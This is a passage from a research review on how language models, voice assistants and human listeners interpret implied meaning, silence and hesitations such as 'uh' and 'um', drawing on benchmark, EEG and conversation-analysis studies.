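Models can also read too much into what someone says. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) keep a question the same and change the situation. "Don't you feel cold?" is a request to close the window if a timid guest says it to a host sitting in the draught, but elsewhere it could be an offer to turn on the heater. On the 400 hardest items, GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 62% and 67%, and people scored 88%. The selection exaggerates this gap, because Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, then favoured those on which people and models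 differed. In one scene, an older sibling confidently offers to carry some of a younger one's heavy shopping. People took this as kindness, but a model took it to mean "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." An assistant that makes this kind of error might mistake a harmless pause for displeasure.

### Longer reasoning, more literal readings

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied only the amount of reasoning within each model. One question they asked was whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys do. In 30 of 40 open models, reasoning made the implied reading less common for "some" ("not all"), "or" ("not both"), or both. GPT-5 chose the implied reading of "some" 21 percentage points less often at high reasoning effort than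 at minimal effort.

Kou and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-8B, and asked for an immediate answer. It chose "not all" in 36% of cases before any reasoning, in 52% after 128 tokens and in 1% after it had finished reasoning. The literal reading is logically correct, since "some" is true even when all the boys play. But a user who says that some of the tests failed normally expects the assistant to conclude that others passed.

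Reasoning generally made models read "some" more literally, but it helped them interpret indirect answers, whose meaning depends more on the situation. Qwen3-8B improved by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers. Two versions of DeepSeek-V4 also chose the implied reading of "some" more often with reasoning switched on. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't consistently make models less literal, and it may not suit an assistant that has to answer quickly.

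### Hints to an email assistant

A model taking a multiple-choice test can tell from the question that there is something to work out, but an assistant carrying out a task gets no such cue. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests to email assistants as hints, observations or statements of need, and checked that each version still asked for the same thing. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra.

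Indirect versions of the requests lowered the assistant's score by 3 points when it only had to answer questions about stored emails. On two benchmarks that required it to carry out tasks with software tools, its success rate fell by 22 points (from 53% with the original requests) and 11 points (from 91%). The assistant mostly left out required actions, and it did not take wrong actions more often.

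Some of this loss may have little to do with implied meaning. Formal wording, which can leave the request explicit, lowered scores by 14 and 12 points on the same two benchmarks. The scoring also counts a missing action as a failure, even when the assistant understood a hint well enough to ask, "Shall I send it?"

### Explaining Grice to a model

Explaining how implied meaning works might help models that fall back on literal readings. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) tested this on 520 PragMega items in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*. One prompt summarised Grice's Cooperative Principle and the four maxims, and told the model to look for a further meaning wherever the literal one seemed to break a maxim. Another summarised relevance theory. Neither contained solved examples or hints about particular items.

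The table gives the percentage of correct answers with a plain prompt, then with the Gricean prompt. Qwen2.5-7B has 7 billion parameters and phi-4 has 14 billion. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o.

| Type of utterance | Qwen2.5-7B | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit | 82 → 72 | 88 → 93 | 97 → 97 |
| Metaphor | 55 → 64 | 79 → 86 | 88 → 96 |
| Indirect request | 78 → 90 | 84 → 94 | 93 → 95 |
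| Irony | 40 → 55 | 74 → 90 | 69 → 92 |
| Broken maxim | 52 → 49 | 65 → 73 | 76 → 89 |
| All items | 61 → 66 | 78 → 88 | 84 → 94 |

Performance on irony improved most. The smallest model gained half as much overall as the other two and got worse at deceit. Relevance theory worked about as well as Grice's theory for GPT-4o (93.5%) and slightly better for Qwen2.5-7B (68%), but it did not help Llama-3.1-8B.

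Sato and colleagues tested whether the content of the theories mattered by inventing a rival in which meaning depends on physical distance, so that anything said within 50 centimetres is a command. With a full description of this theory, GPT-4o scored 87%, no better than when it reasoned step by step without a theory (88%). The full Gricean explanation therefore did contribute something. Its name alone did not, since GPT-4o scored 90% whether the prompt merely mentioned Gricean theory or the invented one.

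Part of the gain may come from the choice of test items rather than better inference. Sato and colleagues chose items that test non-literal meaning, so any prompt that steers a model away from literal options will tend to raise its score. The experiment doesn't show whether the same prompt would make a model find hidden meanings in plain remarks.

Prompts that guide a model's reasoning seem to help stronger models less. Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 97% on PragMega irony with a plain prompt. When Cao and colleagues told it to reason about the speaker's state of mind, its average over all the English tasks fell from 93% to 92%. In Arai and Ren's tests, prompts that guided the reasoning raised the score of GPT-5-nano, a small model, from 41% to 73% but had little or no effect on larger models.

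### Replies without words

All the tests so far contain an utterance to interpret, but silence is more relevant to a report on hesitation. Eo and Lim (2026) studied silence in written text in *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*. They made up 50 everyday situations, each with four possible replies: silence, a facial expression, a movement and an indirect spoken answer. In one situation, A asks whether B can help A move house at the weekend. B's spoken answer is "Oh, my legs hurt," and B's silent reply is "...". Emojis represent facial expressions, and bracketed phrases describe movements, such as pointing to a broken laptop when someone demands a daily report.

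Each item has five options. For B's silence, the right answer is that B is indirectly refusing. One wrong option is that B is agreeing. Another is the literal reading, that B has nothing to say. A third reuses words from the conversation to explain what moving house is, without interpreting B's silence. The last is true but uninformative, stating only that A asked a question and B didn't respond. The model is instructed to choose the best interpretation of the underlying intent and to assume that both people are taking part in good faith, so B's silence should be read as deliberate.

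Eo and Lim tested six students and 15 models, ranging from Llama with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the models did nearly as well as the students on spoken answers. When the answers had no words, the models' scores fell by as much as 59 points.

| | Spoken answer | No words | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 96% | 37% | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 46% | 36 |
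| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 54% | 40 |
| o3 | 96% | 73% | 23 |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 76% | 18 |
| Students | 99% | 91% | 8 |

Silence was hardest, with the models averaging 45% and the students 91%. The models did best on movements, at 67%, probably because a description such as "points to the broken laptop" practically states the reason for the refusal. Silence is written as three dots, so the model has to infer its meaning from the preceding question alone.

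In the three models whose errors Eo and Lim analysed, more than half the wrong answers were true but empty, such as "B didn't respond". Only 11 to 23% got the meaning backwards, for instance by taking a refusal for consent. The failure therefore looks milder than the scores suggest. Leaving a silence uninterpreted might even be sensible outside the test, because people fall silent for many reasons. When Eo and Lim removed the assurance that both people were engaged in the conversation, all four models they retested did worse.

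Solved examples in the prompt helped the larger models, o3 most of all. They barely helped the 14-billion-parameter models and slightly hurt the smallest. This suggests the larger models could make the inference but did not treat silence as a reply until they saw examples of it. Instructions to reason step by step helped less reliably, and they lowered GPT-4o's score by more than 30 points. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

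### Representing an intention and acting on it

A model can give a wrong answer because it missed the speaker's intention or because it registered the intention but failed to use it. Kwon's experiment separates these two causes, using situations in which people share something they have made and want either recognition or criticism. The probe distinguished the two intentions in all six models. But when people wanted recognition, three of the models often offered feedback. Llama-3.1-8B gave a suitable reply only 57% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 60% and Qwen2.5-3B 65%. The other three did so between 82% and 93% of the time.

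A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal states for messages whose intentions are already known, then tests on new messages. If it succeeds, the internal states contain information that distinguishes the intentions, in a form that a simple classifier can read.

That information may still not be the intention itself. When the wording of Kwon's messages revealed the intention, the probe was 100% accurate even at layer 6 of Qwen2.5-3B, early in the model's processing. With more varied wording, accuracy at that layer dropped to 74% and reached 100% only at layer 24, as we would expect if the model works out the intention gradually. The probe might also have been detecting warmth, because people who hint that they want recognition tend to sound warmer. A probe trained on warm messages identified the intention in neutral ones 63 to 83% of the time, depending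 on the model, so it detected more than warmth but did not transfer perfectly. When a probe fails, that is only weak evidence that the information is missing, since the model may represent it in a form the probe cannot detect.

A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see whether its replies change. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, where the probe was perfect, strengthening the pattern for recognition left the share of suitable replies at 67%, about where it had started. The same kind of change at layer 28 raised it to 100%. The pattern evidently affects the reply, but only at a later layer than the one where the probe can first read it reliably. The change also made the two Qwen models with the problem withhold criticism from most people who had asked for it.

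A developer can get much of the benefit by stating the intention in the prompt. An explicit instruction raised the share of suitable replies from Qwen2.5-3B from 65% to 93%, while the vaguer advice to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45%. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) found that users rated replies as more relevant and of better quality when the prompt made the implied intention explicit. But the person writing the instruction must already know what the user wants. Kwon's models are small, and the problem was mild or absent in the larger ones, including a 32-billion-parameter model that replied suitably 78% of the time.

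### What perfect hearing would not fix

Some of the trouble that voice assistants have with implied meaning therefore comes from inference. The best models have little trouble inferring meaning, even irony, when they have a clear scene and a list of possible meanings. Models have more trouble with casual conversation, where speakers rely on knowledge that a reader of the transcript lacks, and older models had even more trouble with silence. The email assistants and Kwon's smaller models also did not always do what the message called for, which better hearing would not solve.

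A developer can test whether an assistant's mistake comes from inference or hearing by giving it a written description of how the user spoke. In the flight example, the developer could write that the user waited a second, said "That could work..." and let their voice trail off. If the assistant asks what is wrong after reading the description but books the night flight after getting the recording, it can make the inference, and the fault lies in how it takes in or uses the sound. If it books the flight both times, better audio processing alone will not help.

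## What hesitation tells a human listener

Telling an assistant that a user waited a second before answering helps only if the delay is informative. Human listeners are the obvious comparison. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, have tested what listeners infer from "uh" and "um". Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk, have timed the silences before people answer. Both groups find that listeners learn something from hesitation, but what they learn depends on the speaker and the question.

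### The evidence that "uh" and "um" are words

Clark and Fox Tree got the idea that "uh" and "um" are words for minor and major delays from an earlier quiz. Smith and Clark (1993) asked 25 students 40 questions each, such as which sport awards the Stanley Cup. The correct answers were single words, so the students had no sentence to plan. On average, they answered 8.83 seconds after the question if they said "um" first, 2.65 seconds if they said "uh", and 2.23 seconds if they said neither. Before they found the answer, they seemed to know roughly how long the search would take.

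Clark and Fox Tree studied the London–Lund corpus, which contains 170,000 words of face-to-face conversation between British adults, mostly academics. Most of the speakers did not know they were being recorded. A further delay followed 61% of the "um"s but only 29% of the "uh"s, and the silences after "um" were more than twice as long. The same difference appeared in messages left on answering machines (69% against 33%) and in spoken retellings of a short film (90% against 76%). Nobody can interrupt a person leaving a message, so the answering-machine figures count against an older theory that speakers say "um" and "uh" mainly to keep their turn.

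"Um" differs from "uh" in more than length. Speakers can stretch both sounds, and they tend to do so when a delay is already under way. Delays came before 48% of stretched filled pauses and 28% of normal ones. The choice between "uh" and "um" was a much better guide than stretching to what came afterwards.

The way speakers pronounce filled pauses suggests some planning. They often attach "uh" to the word before it, as in "and-uh". When they attach it to "the", they say "thee-yuh", with the vowel of "see". A speaker who pronounces "the" this way must have planned the "uh" before finishing the word. In *Pronouncing "the" as "thee" to signal problems in speaking*, Fox Tree and Clark (1997) found that people stopped speaking straight after "thee" in 81% of cases.

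Speakers can also hold back filled pauses. Lecturers at Columbia University produced 3.23 a minute in lectures and 5.18 in interviews, although they paused more when lecturing. In another experiment, people speaking in time to a metronome produced 2.06 a minute, compared with 8.98 when they spoke freely at the same rate. The recorded inaugural speeches of American presidents between 1940 and 1996 contain no "uh" or "um". Clark and Fox Tree conclude that the sounds are signals, because speakers choose among "uh", "um" and silence, and the choice contributes to what they mean.

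Even on this account, speakers announce few of their delays. In the London–Lund conversations, "uh" or "um" came before only about 4% of the silences between phrases and about 10% of those within a phrase. A listener therefore can't conclude from a missing "um" that the speaker had no trouble.

### The case for symptoms

The psycholinguist Willem Levelt argued in 1989 that "uh" shows that a speaker's trouble is current or recent, and that it doesn't seem to mean anything else. Corley and Stewart (2008), in *Hesitation Disfluencies in Spontaneous Speech*, reviewed the later evidence and came to a similar view, on which "um" is a symptom of the speaker's trouble. They agreed that listeners are highly sensitive to hesitation, but found little evidence that speakers produce it intentionally or that "um" is a word in the usual sense.

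Many of the findings fit both theories. If trouble in planning causes "um", then "um" will come before long delays, and listeners who have noticed this will use it. Kraljic and Brennan proposed three criteria in 2005 for deciding whether speakers design a feature of their speech for the listener. Speakers must produce it regularly, listeners must be able to interpret it, and its use must vary with what the speaker intends to communicate. Heavy breathing on the stairs meets the first two criteria, so only the third separates a signal from a symptom.

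In 2012, Finlayson and Corley tested the third criterion directly by keeping the task equally difficult and varying whether the speaker had a partner to inform. Language Log's *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?* contrasts their study with Clark and Fox Tree's. Finlayson and Corley's speakers were no more disfluent in dialogue than in monologue. This is evidence against the claim that people say "um" for a listener's benefit, but it is not decisive, because speaking habits can persist when they benefit nobody, as when people gesture on the telephone.

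The evidence about lecturers and presidents is also less conclusive than it looks. It shows that people can suppress filled pauses, but they can also suppress yawns, which are still symptoms of tiredness. The contrast between "um" and "uh" is better evidence that they are words, since there is no obvious reason for a symptom to come in two forms that predict different delays. Yet Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, studied how people judge each other's answers and found no support for a difference in meaning between the two. The present evidence shows much more clearly that filled pauses inform listeners than that speakers intend them to.

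### Expecting something new or difficult

Listeners react to a filled pause before they have heard the next word. Arnold and colleagues showed this in 2004 by tracking people's eye movements as they followed spoken instructions to move objects around a display. The first instruction mentioned one object, such as a candle. The next referred either to the candle again or to a camel, which nobody had mentioned. Because "candle" and "camel" begin with the same sounds, the word was briefly ambiguous. During that time, people tended to look at the candle after a fluent "the" and at the camel after "thee, uh". The hesitation had led them to expect something new, which makes sense because speakers usually have less trouble naming an object a second time.

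Arnold, Hudson Kam and Tanenhaus (2007) tested whether listeners consider why a speaker hesitates. Their displays contained familiar objects, such as ice cream cones, and unfamiliar squiggly shapes. Listeners who heard "Click on thee, uh, red..." expected an unfamiliar shape as soon as they heard the colour. The researchers told another group that the speaker had object agnosia, a condition that makes it difficult to name even ordinary things. These listeners heard the same sounds, but their preference for unfamiliar shapes was much weaker, because a speaker with agnosia might hesitate over a familiar object too.

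In a third experiment, beeps and construction noises gave the speaker another reason to hesitate. Listeners did not take the noises into account and still expected an unfamiliar shape. They could use a general fact about the speaker, but they did not work out whether a noise had caused each "uh".

Corley, MacGregor and Donaldson (2007) studied how hesitation affects listeners using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. They measured the N400, a negative change in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins and is larger when the word fits its context poorly. Participants heard sentences with predictable or unpredictable endings. If a speaker says "my bad habit is biting my...", the next word will probably be "nails", so "tongue" produces a larger N400. When "er" came before the last word, the difference in N400 between predictable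 and unpredictable endings was smaller. The hesitation seems to have made listeners expect the obvious word less strongly. In a later memory test, participants were also more likely to recognise words that had followed an "er".

Part of the benefit may come from extra time to listen. Badaya (2023), in *The Relationship Between Disfluencies, Associations, and Inferences in Speech Comprehension*, considers this a likely explanation but not a sufficient one. In one experiment, listeners saw pairs of objects with common and uncommon names, such as a train and an accordion. A filled pause helped native listeners recognise the uncommon word but not the common one, whether the speaker was native or not. Extra time alone should have helped with both. The pause helped non-native listeners with both words when the speaker was non-native, but only with the uncommon word when the speaker was native.

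*Learning the meaning of "um"* (2011) reviews eye-tracking studies indicating that, by the age of two and a half, children use disfluencies to infer what a speaker is about to refer to.

### Judging whether a speaker knows the answer

Hesitation helped listeners predict a word in the experiments with candles and ice cream cones. It can also affect what they think of the speaker once the answer is complete. Brennan and Williams studied this with a general knowledge quiz. Respondents answered questions aloud and rated how strongly they felt they knew each answer. Other people then listened to recordings of the replies and judged how likely the respondent was to know the answer.

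When a respondent gave an answer, listeners took a long delay or a rising tone as a sign that the respondent was less likely to know. When the reply was "I don't know" or something similar, a long delay had the opposite effect. Listeners thought a respondent who had searched for a while was more likely to know the answer, and perhaps to recognise it on a list, because someone who says "I don't know" at once has probably never known it.

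The original replies differed in many ways besides timing, so in a further experiment Brennan and Williams edited recordings to make the delay either one second or five. The pattern was the same. Listeners rated answers lower and non-answers higher when the delay contained a filled pause than when it was silent.

In both cases the delay showed that the respondent was searching. The listener could learn about the respondent's knowledge only by combining the delay with the words that followed, so a rule that a pause means doubt could not have produced these judgements.

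### The silence before an answer

The average gap between turns in conversation is about 200 to 300 milliseconds. Psycholinguists estimate that planning even a simple utterance takes at least 600 milliseconds, so listeners must start preparing a reply before the other person has finished. Because gaps are usually so short, people notice a pause of one second.

Conversation analysts have long noticed that people hesitate before turning somebody down. They call accepting an invitation the preferred response and refusing it the dispreferred one. The terms describe which response the invitation calls for, regardless of what people want, so a guest who dreads the party may still feel pressure to say yes.

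Listeners sometimes act on a silence before any answer comes. In a much-cited recording, one speaker asks, "D'they have a good cook there?" After 1.7 seconds of silence, the same speaker tries again with "Nothing special?" The other person then says "No" and explains that everybody takes turns. The silence apparently suggested to the first speaker that the answer was no, and the second question made it easy to say so.

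For *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, Kendrick and Torreira (2015) went through 185 recorded telephone calls and found 195 responses they could time precisely, each to a request, offer, invitation, proposal or suggestion. They counted 123 (63%) as acceptances and the other 72 (37%) as refusals, a category that included replies in which the speaker merely failed to accept.

Most refusals did not come late, although textbooks had suggested that they usually would. The most common gap before the first word of a response was about the same for refusals and acceptances. But refusals outnumbered acceptances once the gap reached roughly 700 milliseconds. A quarter of the refusals came that late, compared with 9% of the acceptances.

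Those percentages correspond to about 18 refusals and 11 acceptances. A listener who took every gap above 700 milliseconds as a refusal would have been wrong in 11 of 29 cases and missed three-quarters of the refusals. The sounds at the start of the response were more useful, as the table shows. The figure for long gaps was calculated from the counts above, and the others are Kendrick and Torreira's.

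| What the listener notices | Responses that are refusals |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 37% |
| First word after more than about 700 ms | 62% |
| Response begins with an in-breath | 60% |
| Response begins with "uhm" or "um" | 67% |
| Response begins with "well" | 78% |
| No in-breath, "uhm" or "well" | 21% |

Before the response begins, a listener who knows only these overall rates has 0.95 bits of uncertainty about whether it will be a refusal. Learning whether the first word took longer than 700 milliseconds reduces this to 0.92 bits on average, while learning whether the response began with an in-breath, "uhm" or "well" reduces it to 0.83. A long gap changes the more likely answer from yes to no, but it leaves the listener about as uncertain as before, and most responses don't have a long gap. These numbers are rough because the sample has so few late responses. They are also based only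 on whether the gap was long or short, so knowing the exact timing might reduce the uncertainty further.

The measured delay also depends on which sound counts as the start of the reply. In one call, Rose invites Bea over for coffee that morning. Bea breathes out, says "Well", calls the offer sweet and explains that she has to stay near the phone. Her first sound comes 151 milliseconds after the invitation, which is quick, but her first word after the breath and the "well" comes 767 milliseconds after it. Refusals often begin with an early breath, so measuring only the silence can make a hesitant reply look prompt.

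Delay may be a better sign of reservations than of refusal. Kendrick and Torreira found that after gaps even slightly over 300 milliseconds, an unqualified acceptance was less likely, and a response, whether yes or no, was more likely to come with hedges, conditions or excuses. The reply "That could work...", after a second of silence, fits this pattern well, because the user agrees to the night flight but leaves room for an objection.

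### Changing only the gap

In natural recordings, people who answer late may also sound different. To isolate the effect of the delay, experimenters can change the length of the silence and leave the recorded words alone. Roberts, Francis and Morgan (2006) did this with simulated telephone calls in which one person asks for a favour, such as a lift, and the other says "Sure!" They set the gap before "Sure!" at 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. The longer the gap, the less willing the speaker seemed to listeners, even though every speaker had agreed.

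Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, tested whether a gap before a response changes what listeners expect to hear. They took 120 requests, offers, proposals and invitations from Dutch telephone calls and followed each with a gap of 300 or 1,000 milliseconds, filled with background noise from the same call. They then added either "ja" (yes) or "nee" (no), spoken in a neutral tone and cut from elsewhere in the recordings. The analysis covered EEG recordings from 32 listeners.

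After the short gap, "nee" produced a larger N400 than "ja", as we would expect if listeners were prepared for a yes. After the long gap, the difference disappeared. The researchers had considered that "ja" might then become the more surprising word, but found no sign of it. A second of silence removed the expectation of a yes without creating an equally strong expectation of a no. This agrees with the telephone data, in which yes and no were about equally likely after a long gap.

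In a questionnaire afterwards, only one participant mentioned noticing anything about the timing of the answers, so people evidently use gaps without paying conscious attention to them. "Nee" produced a second, later EEG response, regardless of the gap. Bögels and colleagues suggest that this response reflects the negative social consequences of a refusal, but they cannot rule out the simpler explanation that "nee" is less common than "ja" in Dutch.

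The participants were overhearing strangers, and the effect could be larger for someone waiting for an answer to their own invitation. The refusals were also unusually blunt, since a bare "no" makes up only about a quarter of dispreferred responses in real conversation.

### One pause, many causes

The same hesitation can mean opposite things. Clark and Fox Tree collected 16 interpretations of "uh" and "um" from earlier research and their own examples, including that the speaker wants to keep the turn and that the speaker wants to give it up. At the end of an interview, an applicant says, "now I have to see the u:h", which invites help, and the interviewer supplies "Tutor to Women Students". In another recording, a man trying to remember a novel he has read says "u:m", then "oh", then *Lord of the Flies*, and the interviewer lets him finish.

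Hesitation can also give listeners different impressions of the speaker. Quiz respondents who said "um" before an answer sounded less sure of it. But in a study by Christenfeld (1995), listeners judged speakers more relaxed when they heard the original "uh"s and "um"s than when silent pauses replaced them.

Suppose that somebody asks a question and hears nothing for a second. At least eight explanations are possible, and several may apply at once:

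- The other person is looking for a word, like the speaker in the London–Lund corpus who breaks off to say "can't find the word".
- They are in doubt about a fact. Asked what rate of pay was usual, another speaker in the corpus hesitated twice and said "I ought to know this" before guessing.
- They are still choosing. A guest offered vermouth, whisky or wine said "uh" and then "oh dear".
- They are reluctant to agree.
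- They have made up their mind to refuse and are looking for a polite way to do it.
- They did not catch the question.
- They are speaking a second language, and need longer to put the sentence together.
- They stutter. Someone who stutters may know exactly what to say and be unable to start the first sound.

Even an experienced observer may be unable to tell some causes of hesitation apart. In *Social and Cognitive Influences on the Timing of Other-Initiations of Repair*, Mertens (2019) studied the delay before people ask a speaker to repeat or explain something. People may wait because asking is socially awkward or because they need time to process what they heard, and either would produce a late "What?"

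The meaning of a hesitation also depends on convention. In Japanese, leaving a sentence unfinished can be a standard, polite way to refuse, as *Different Neural Responses for Unfinished Sentence as a Conventional Indirect Refusal* explains. A native listener can understand the refusal at once, but a foreigner may wait for the rest of the sentence. Which answer is difficult to give also depends on the question. In 2013 a Toronto councillor asked Mayor Rob Ford whether he had bought illegal drugs in the past two years. Ford said nothing for eight seconds, then answered "Yes I have." Anyone who had learned that long pauses come before "no" would have predicted the wrong answer.

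### How context narrows the choice

A user who waits a second before saying "That could work..." about a night flight might be reluctant or might be checking a calendar, and context can change the odds considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in four is reluctant, and that 60% of reluctant users wait at least a second before answering, compared with 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 users, 150 reluctant ones and 75 others will pause, so a pause raises the chance that a user is reluctant from 25% to 67%.

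Now suppose the users are speaking a second language and often need a moment to begin. They pause before half of their answers when they are contented and before 70% when they are reluctant. Out of 1,000 such users, 175 reluctant and 375 contented users will pause. The same pause now raises the chance that a user is reluctant from 25% to only 32%.

How a listener interprets a pause also depends on the question that came before it. If the agent has just read out three flights with different times and prices, anybody would need a moment to compare them. If it has offered a single flight that matches everything the user asked for, there is less to work out, so reluctance becomes a better explanation for the delay. A trailing "That could work..." strengthens the suspicion of reluctance, whereas "Perfect, book it" after the same pause would suggest that the user had been checking a calendar.

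Face to face, listeners can also see where the other person is looking. Kendrick and Holler (2017), in *Gaze Direction Signals Response Preference in Conversation*, recorded conversations between people wearing eye-tracking glasses. Most people looked at the questioner when they gave a preferred response and looked away when they gave a dispreferred one. Listeners on the telephone don't have this clue, so they must rely more on the voice and on what the two people have already said.

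Experiments in *Listening Between the Lines* (Li, 2024) suggest that people take a speaker's motives into account. In one of the test sentences, a candidate in an interview says, "I got, uh, some 'A's in my Psychology courses". "Some" leaves the number open, and a candidate who wants to impress has a reason to make a few good grades sound like more, so the "uh" may lead listeners to suspect that there were not many. Someone admitting to having eaten "uh, some" of a colleague's biscuits would probably want to make the number sound smaller, so the same hesitation would suggest that they had eaten a lot.

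Li tracked how participants moved a computer mouse as they chose an interpretation. Hesitation affected their choices differently depending on the social situation and the speaker's goals, and it did so early, while they were still moving the mouse. Li concludes that listeners quickly infer the speaker's purposes instead of applying a fixed rule that hesitation means deception.

### When listeners misread hesitation

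Badaya's experiments on lying led to almost the opposite conclusion. Participants played a game in which a speaker named one of two objects as the hiding place of some treasure. The speaker might be lying, so participants had to decide which object to click on. They were more likely to choose the unnamed object if the speaker had produced a filled pause. Their eyes began to move towards it shortly after they heard the name of the other object.

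Some of the speakers were using their second language, which gave them an obvious innocent reason to hesitate. Listeners still suspected them of lying as readily as they suspected native speakers, even when the listeners were using a second language themselves. Badaya infers that people were following a stereotype of how a liar sounds. The stereotype may have begun as reasoning about why a speaker was having trouble, which became automatic with repetition.

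Listeners have some reason to suspect hesitant speakers of lying. Bögels and colleagues cite research in which people left longer silences before lies than before true statements. But a silence before an answer differs from an "um" within it, and a tendency across many speakers is weak evidence that any one of them is lying.

Li and Badaya may disagree partly because they varied different things. Listeners adjusted when Li changed what the speaker stood to gain, but not when Badaya changed how difficult it was for the speaker to talk. The experiment with object agnosia shows that people can allow for a speaker's difficulties, but the researchers had told them about the condition in advance. People may need such a prompt before they consider that a speaker is hesitating because talking is difficult. If so, someone who stutters or speaks with a foreign accent is at particular risk of seeming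 evasive or reluctant.

Listeners also respond to hesitation differently. In Li's version of the treasure game, hesitation again made people less likely to click on the object the speaker named. However, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about autistic traits were quicker to look at the named object after a hesitant instruction, which suggests they considered the literal meaning first.

Knowing the speaker would help with many of these errors, because people hesitate at very different rates. Among the 65 people who contributed more than 1,000 words each to the London–Lund conversations, rates ranged from 1.2 to 88.5 filled pauses per 1,000 words. An "um" from the speaker with the lowest rate is rare and may deserve a follow-up question, while the speaker with the highest rate produces a filled pause about every eleven words. A stranger who hears only one answer cannot tell which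 kind of speaker gave it.

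## What transcripts and speech tokens leave out

The language model in a cascaded system works from a transcript, while an audio-language model works from vectors or tokens computed from the sound. Both inputs omit some of the information in speech, and the loss matters more when the voice conveys more meaning beyond the words.

### How much the voice adds to the words

Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated this in bits. They chose three things a listener might want to know about a sentence: whether it is sarcastic, which of ten emotional categories it belongs to, and whether it is a question. For each, they trained some classifiers on transcripts and others on recordings. The text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, and the best audio classifiers used the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser.

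A classifier's average penalty, calculated the same way as a language model's in training, estimates how much uncertainty remains about whether a clip is sarcastic once the classifier has the transcript or the recording. Half of the clips were sarcastic, so the uncertainty began at 1 bit. The transcripts removed about 0.02 bits and the recordings about 0.22, so the voice adds an estimated 0.20 bits.

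| | Source of the clips | Added by the voice | Information in audio compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Sitcoms | 0.20 bits | More than 10 times |
| Emotion | Podcasts | 0.46 bits | More than 10 times |
| Question or not | Podcasts | 0.38 bits | 2.4 times |

The figure for emotion is the largest partly because there is more initial uncertainty with ten categories than with two. As a share of that uncertainty, the recordings removed about as much for emotion (20%) as for sarcasm (22%). Questions are easier to identify from text because word order usually marks them, as in "Are you coming?" But only melody or a question mark makes "You're leaving already" a question, and the researchers had removed the question marks.

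If the estimates for sarcasm were exact, a listener choosing between two possible meanings could be right at most about 58% of the time from the words alone and about 77% of the time from the recording. Hearing the voice helps a lot, but a single sentence still leaves considerable room for error.

The estimates are not exact, however. A weak classifier misses some of the information in its channel, so each estimate is a minimum, and the difference between two estimates could be too high or too low. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a stronger text model might extract more information from the words, which would reduce the share attributed to the voice. The recordings also contain sounds that are neither words nor prosody, such as audience laughter in a sitcom, which could help a classifier detect sarcasm.

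The restriction to one sentence matters more for an assistant, which usually has the whole conversation. Yadavalli and colleagues expect earlier sentences to add a good deal to what the text conveys. There is evidence that prosody partly repeats what the surrounding words convey. In *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context*, Regev, Ohams and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict how audiobook narrators would pronounce each word, and varied how many neighbouring words the models received. Predictions of pitch, loudness and emphasis improved as the models received more earlier words, up to a limit of three to eight depending on the feature. Later words generally stopped helping after the first one or two.

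The results for timing were different. Earlier words did not help predict a word's duration once the model was given the word itself, and only the last two helped predict the pause after it. A long transcript may therefore be a poor substitute for hearing a hesitation. But audiobooks are weak evidence on this point, because narrators read finished sentences and don't have to decide what to say, and almost 90% of the words had no pause after them.

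*Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (Min, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) included spontaneous conversation, where pauses and word durations reduced uncertainty about a sentence's grammatical structure by up to 10.2%. The researchers found no evidence that timing added anything once a model also had the words. So a pause can be redundant as a clue to grammar and still be informative about the speaker's attitude. None of these studies measured reluctance, so the size of the loss in the flight example is unknown.

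### How a recogniser loses an "um"

Suppose the user who would rather not fly at night waits a second and then says, trailing off, "Um, that could, uh, that could work..." A typical recogniser will output "That could work." It leaves out the second of silence, the two filled pauses and the restart, and adds a full stop that makes the answer look settled. Many recognisers also output start and end times for each stretch of speech, so the silence may survive as a gap between two times, but the language model receives those times only if a developer passes them on.

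Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, investigated where the speech recogniser Qwen3-ASR loses filled pauses ("uh" and "um"). Its encoder converts the sound into vectors, and its decoder produces the transcript from them one token at a time, much as a language model would. On recordings of meetings, Qwen3-ASR transcribed only 6.6% of the filled pauses. Kim made the decoder follow a correct transcript and checked how it ranked the possible next tokens wherever the speaker had said a filled pause. The word after the pause usually ranked first, and the pause itself usually ranked second or third.

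Kim then applied the decoder's output step to each of its 28 layers to see what the decoder would have written if it had stopped there. The filled pause ranked above the next word in 81% of cases at layer 17 and in 19% by layer 23. The recogniser had detected the sound, but its later layers favoured a fluent continuation.

Whisper often leaves out filler words, probably because it was trained on tidy transcripts, and retraining can change this. *Prompting Whisper for Joint Speech Transcription and Diarization* reports that further training raised a version of Whisper's recognition of seven common filler words from 7% to 63%. *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* (2025) reports that training Whisper on transcripts that mark each "um" and "uh" lowered its overall word error rate to 5.5%, a relative reduction of 11.3% compared with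 training on transcripts that omit them.

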